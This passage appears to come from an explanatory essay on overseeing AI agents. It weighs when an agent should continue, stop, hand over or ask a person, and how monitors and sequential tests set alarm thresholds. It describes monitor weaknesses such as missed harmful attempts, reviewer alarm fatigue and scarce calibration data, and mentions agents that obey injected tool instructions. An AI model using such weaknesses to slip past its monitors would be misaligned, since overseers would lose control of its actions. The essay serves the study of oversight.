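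The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people because of their own bad character. Timmerman and Cohen describe a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, yet under actualism he ought to kill the one. Jackson and Pargetter reply that what he ought to do depends on which options he is comparing. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) reproduces a passage in which they separate the question of which options to compare from the question of how to evaluate each one. Among complete plans for both days, he ought to kill nobody. He ought to kill the one only when he compares today's acts alone, and even that would not hold if he were going to kill nobody tomorrow. A drawback of this reply is that it implies someone can have a duty to agree and write a review without having a duty to agree.

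The dispute matters less for an overseer than it first seems. Suppose a friend knows that the professor will procrastinate. Some possibilists accept that the friend should advise her to decline, even though they think she ought to agree. The friend can't write the review, so the best option is to prevent the worst outcome. An overseer is in the same position and has to treat the agent's later choices as facts to predict. What the agent could have done still matters when the company decides how to retrain it.

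A third view, securitism, is very close to the who-controls-it rule. On this view, a person should do the best they can, treating as fixed only what they cannot control at that moment. If the professor can make a decision today that will make her write the review, she should agree. If no decision today would make her write it, she should decline, as she should if the review depended on an unreliable colleague. Critics object that securitism, too, sometimes requires terrible acts from people with terrible dispositions.

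Timmerman and Cohen also describe a problem for possibilism that applies to best-case scoring. In their example, Apathetic Andy will donate to charity tomorrow only if he reads some moral philosophy tonight. Possibilism permits him to play video games instead, because he could donate tomorrow either way. It gives him no reason to improve his future behavior, just as V_best gives the company no reason to install the nightly check.

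### When to hand over or ask

The best alternative to continuing is often something other than stopping. Suppose the company also has a migration script that loses records once in 1,000 runs but is slow, so it is worth only 6 points. The company could also ask an engineer to review the agent's plan, which would use 3 points' worth of the engineer's time. The engineer approves every safe run and stops 95 percent of the harmful ones.

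| Choice | No later check | Check undoes 90% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | −10.2 | 7.8 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over to the script | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Ask the engineer | 5.8 | 6.7 |

Continuing is best with the check, and asking is best without it. The company also has to measure the engineer's behavior, because without the check, the script would be the better choice if the engineer stopped fewer than 91 percent of harmful runs. If the engineer approved everything, asking would be worth −13.2, which is worse than never asking.

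The same comparison can produce a simple threshold. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through an answer. It should hand over when its own chance of success is below

q − γ/L + K/L

where q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over, L is the cost of a wrong answer, and K is the cost of finishing the answer alone. With q = 0.95, γ = 3, L = 100 and K = 1, the threshold is 0.93. If a wrong answer costs only 10, it falls to 0.75.

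This threshold leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Suppose the small model's chance of success is 0.92 and its next step will change this to either 0.98 or 0.86, with equal odds. Handing over now has an expected loss of 8, which is 3 for the handover plus 5 for a 5 percent chance of an error with a loss of 100. If the model takes the next step first, it can finish alone at 0.98, with an expected loss of 2, or hand over at 0.86, with an expected loss of 8. The average is 5, ignoring computation, so waiting is better even though the average forecast is still 0.92.

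Shaikh counts errors only in the final answer, so the only downside of waiting is the computation it takes. But if an agent is about to delete records, its next step may do the damage. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, therefore requires approval for irreversible actions such as deleting a database. It also requires an agent to contact a person when its confidence is low or it is stuck in a loop.

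Shaikh also proves that the extra cost of a hand-over rule depends on how accurately success is forecast. A model that is confidently wrong never hands over, however well the threshold is chosen. In a test with two Qwen coding models, handing over partway through did better than deciding after a complete answer, at equal cost. The test used one fixed threshold, so it didn't measure the value of waiting.

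People have limited attention, so the best time for an agent to ask a question depends on how much the question burdens them. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can search for missing information or ask a person. It should ask immediately if the penalty for submitting a question is at most 1.5, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60. Asking too early and asking too late are both errors, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) measures them separately in coding agents. Some agents keep trying after they have enough evidence that they are blocked, and others give up on a fault they could have repaired.

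### The case against caution

A cautious overseer risks more than some lost work, because frequent checks make false alarms very common. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each check independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a safe run has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm over 10 checks and a 64 percent chance over 20.

Suppose the company monitors its agent with 10 such checks and the monitor catches 90 percent of harmful runs. Among 1,000 runs, it flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 393 of the 980 safe ones. If every alarm stops the run and there is no nightly check, the average run is worth 3.9, compared with −10.2 without the monitor. Even a very high false-alarm rate can therefore be acceptable when a harmful run loses a hundred times what the task is worth. If a harmful run loses only 100, however, the monitor lowers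 the average from 7.8 to 5.7, because stopping so many safe runs loses more than stopping the harmful ones saves.

The company could keep more of the work by having an engineer review each alarm, at 3 points per review. But only 4 percent of the alarms are genuine, and an engineer who has approved twenty harmless runs in a row may stop reading closely, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. The table compares this monitor with a stricter one that flags 5 percent of safe runs and catches 70 percent of harmful runs.

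| Monitor and engineer | Alarms in 1,000 runs | Genuine alarms | Value per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive monitor, careful engineer | 411 | 4% | 6.6 |
| Sensitive monitor, engineer approves half the harmful runs it flags | 411 | 4% | −2.4 |
| Stricter monitor, careful engineer | 63 | 22% | 3.6 |

The sensitive monitor is better only if the engineer stays careful. These numbers are invented, so a company would have to measure how careful its own reviewers are, for example by occasionally adding a harmful test run to the queue.

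When stopping is itself dangerous, as in the driving test by Pandya and colleagues, stopping has a value below 0, so the case for continuing is stronger than in the database example.

### Thresholds that limit false alarms

Researchers have developed several ways to keep false alarms below a chosen limit, which accurate forecasts alone don't guarantee. Suppose a company wants to stop at most 10 percent of the runs that would succeed, so it stops any run whose predicted chance of success falls below 0.1. Out of 1,000 runs, the predicted chance falls to just under 0.1 for 900 and rises to 1 for the other 100. The forecasts are accurate, so about 90 of the 900 would have succeeded, along with all of the other 100. The company has stopped about 90 of the 190 runs that would have succeeded, or 47 percent.

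Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, solve this with a sequential test, which stays valid however often someone looks at the result. After each step, a verifier scores the agent's work, and the test computes

M = probability of these scores in failed runs / probability of these scores in successful runs

The test stops the run if M rises above a threshold. If M is exact, a threshold of 1/α stops at most a fraction α of the runs that would have succeeded, counting all steps together. On those runs, M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit. Its average stays at 1, so it reaches 20 in at most 1 in 20 of them.

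By Bayes' rule, M is also the current odds of failure divided by the odds at the start. If 80 percent of runs succeed and this run's forecast chance of success has fallen to 20 percent, the odds of failure have risen from 1/4 to 4, so M is 16. A 10 percent limit sets the threshold at 10 and stops this run, but a 5 percent limit sets it at 20 and lets the run continue.

In practice, M is only an estimate, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from the highest M in each successful run, with a margin for the small sample. *PrefixGuard* uses its risk scores in much the same way, but without the margin. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit at 40 percent.

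| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own score | 60% | 84% |
| Sequential test with a standard theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Threshold from data on the verifier's own score | 12% | 36% |

Only the last two methods stayed within the limit, and E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the other. On competition mathematics, stopping runs that seemed likely to fail let the system keep 86 percent of its original accuracy with 84 percent of the tokens. The other methods needed at least 98 percent of the tokens for similar accuracy.

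*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about simple thresholds. In its tests, one threshold on the verifier's score caught about as many failures as E-valuator and raised alarms earlier, about halfway through each incorrect solution. The measure of delay counts only the failures that each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late in a run looks slower. These tests also used different verifiers, with probabilities computed by classifiers, while some verifiers in the earlier study wrote their scores as text. Written scores tend to repeat a few round numbers, so a threshold can be adjusted only in large steps, which may explain the 12 percent in the table.

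The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. With false alarms limited to about 30 percent, thresholds on a process reward model's scores caught more than 90 percent of incorrect solutions, while thresholds on the language model's own token probabilities, which require no extra model, caught about half.

All these guarantees require enough safe runs that resemble the future ones. Gao calculates that a company needs at least 59 independent safe runs to be 95 percent confident that false alarms stay below 5 percent. With fewer runs, no finite threshold meets that standard. Schirmer and colleagues also use a weaker guarantee that holds only on average and requires 19 runs.

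Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal activations and found that those that ranked cases well often failed to produce usable alarms. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results, one monitor ranked a random harmful attempt above a random safe case 92 percent of the time. At the threshold meant for 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. Thresholds meant for 10 percent false alarms produced 19 to 20 percent on the test cases. A second benchmark had only 23 independent safe cases, too few to certify even a 10 percent limit on false alarms, so the monitor had no threshold.

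Most of these error limits apply to an average over many runs or a single calibration. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) aims to limit errors at every moment of one deployment by letting a model act only when the evidence so far supports acting. Of the ten methods compared, its method was the only one that stayed within the limit in every test and still let the model act.

Limiting false alarms doesn't limit harm. In the 98 percent example, the odds of harm start at 1 to 49. A sequential test with a 5 percent limit on false alarms waits until M reaches 20, when the chance of harm is 29 percent. With the nightly check, continuing stops being worthwhile when the chance of harm reaches 9.1 percent, at an M of 4.9. A threshold of 4.9 could flag up to 20 percent of safe runs, and at these costs the company should accept that. Without the check, the agent is already too risky at the start, so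 the company shouldn't wait for an alarm.
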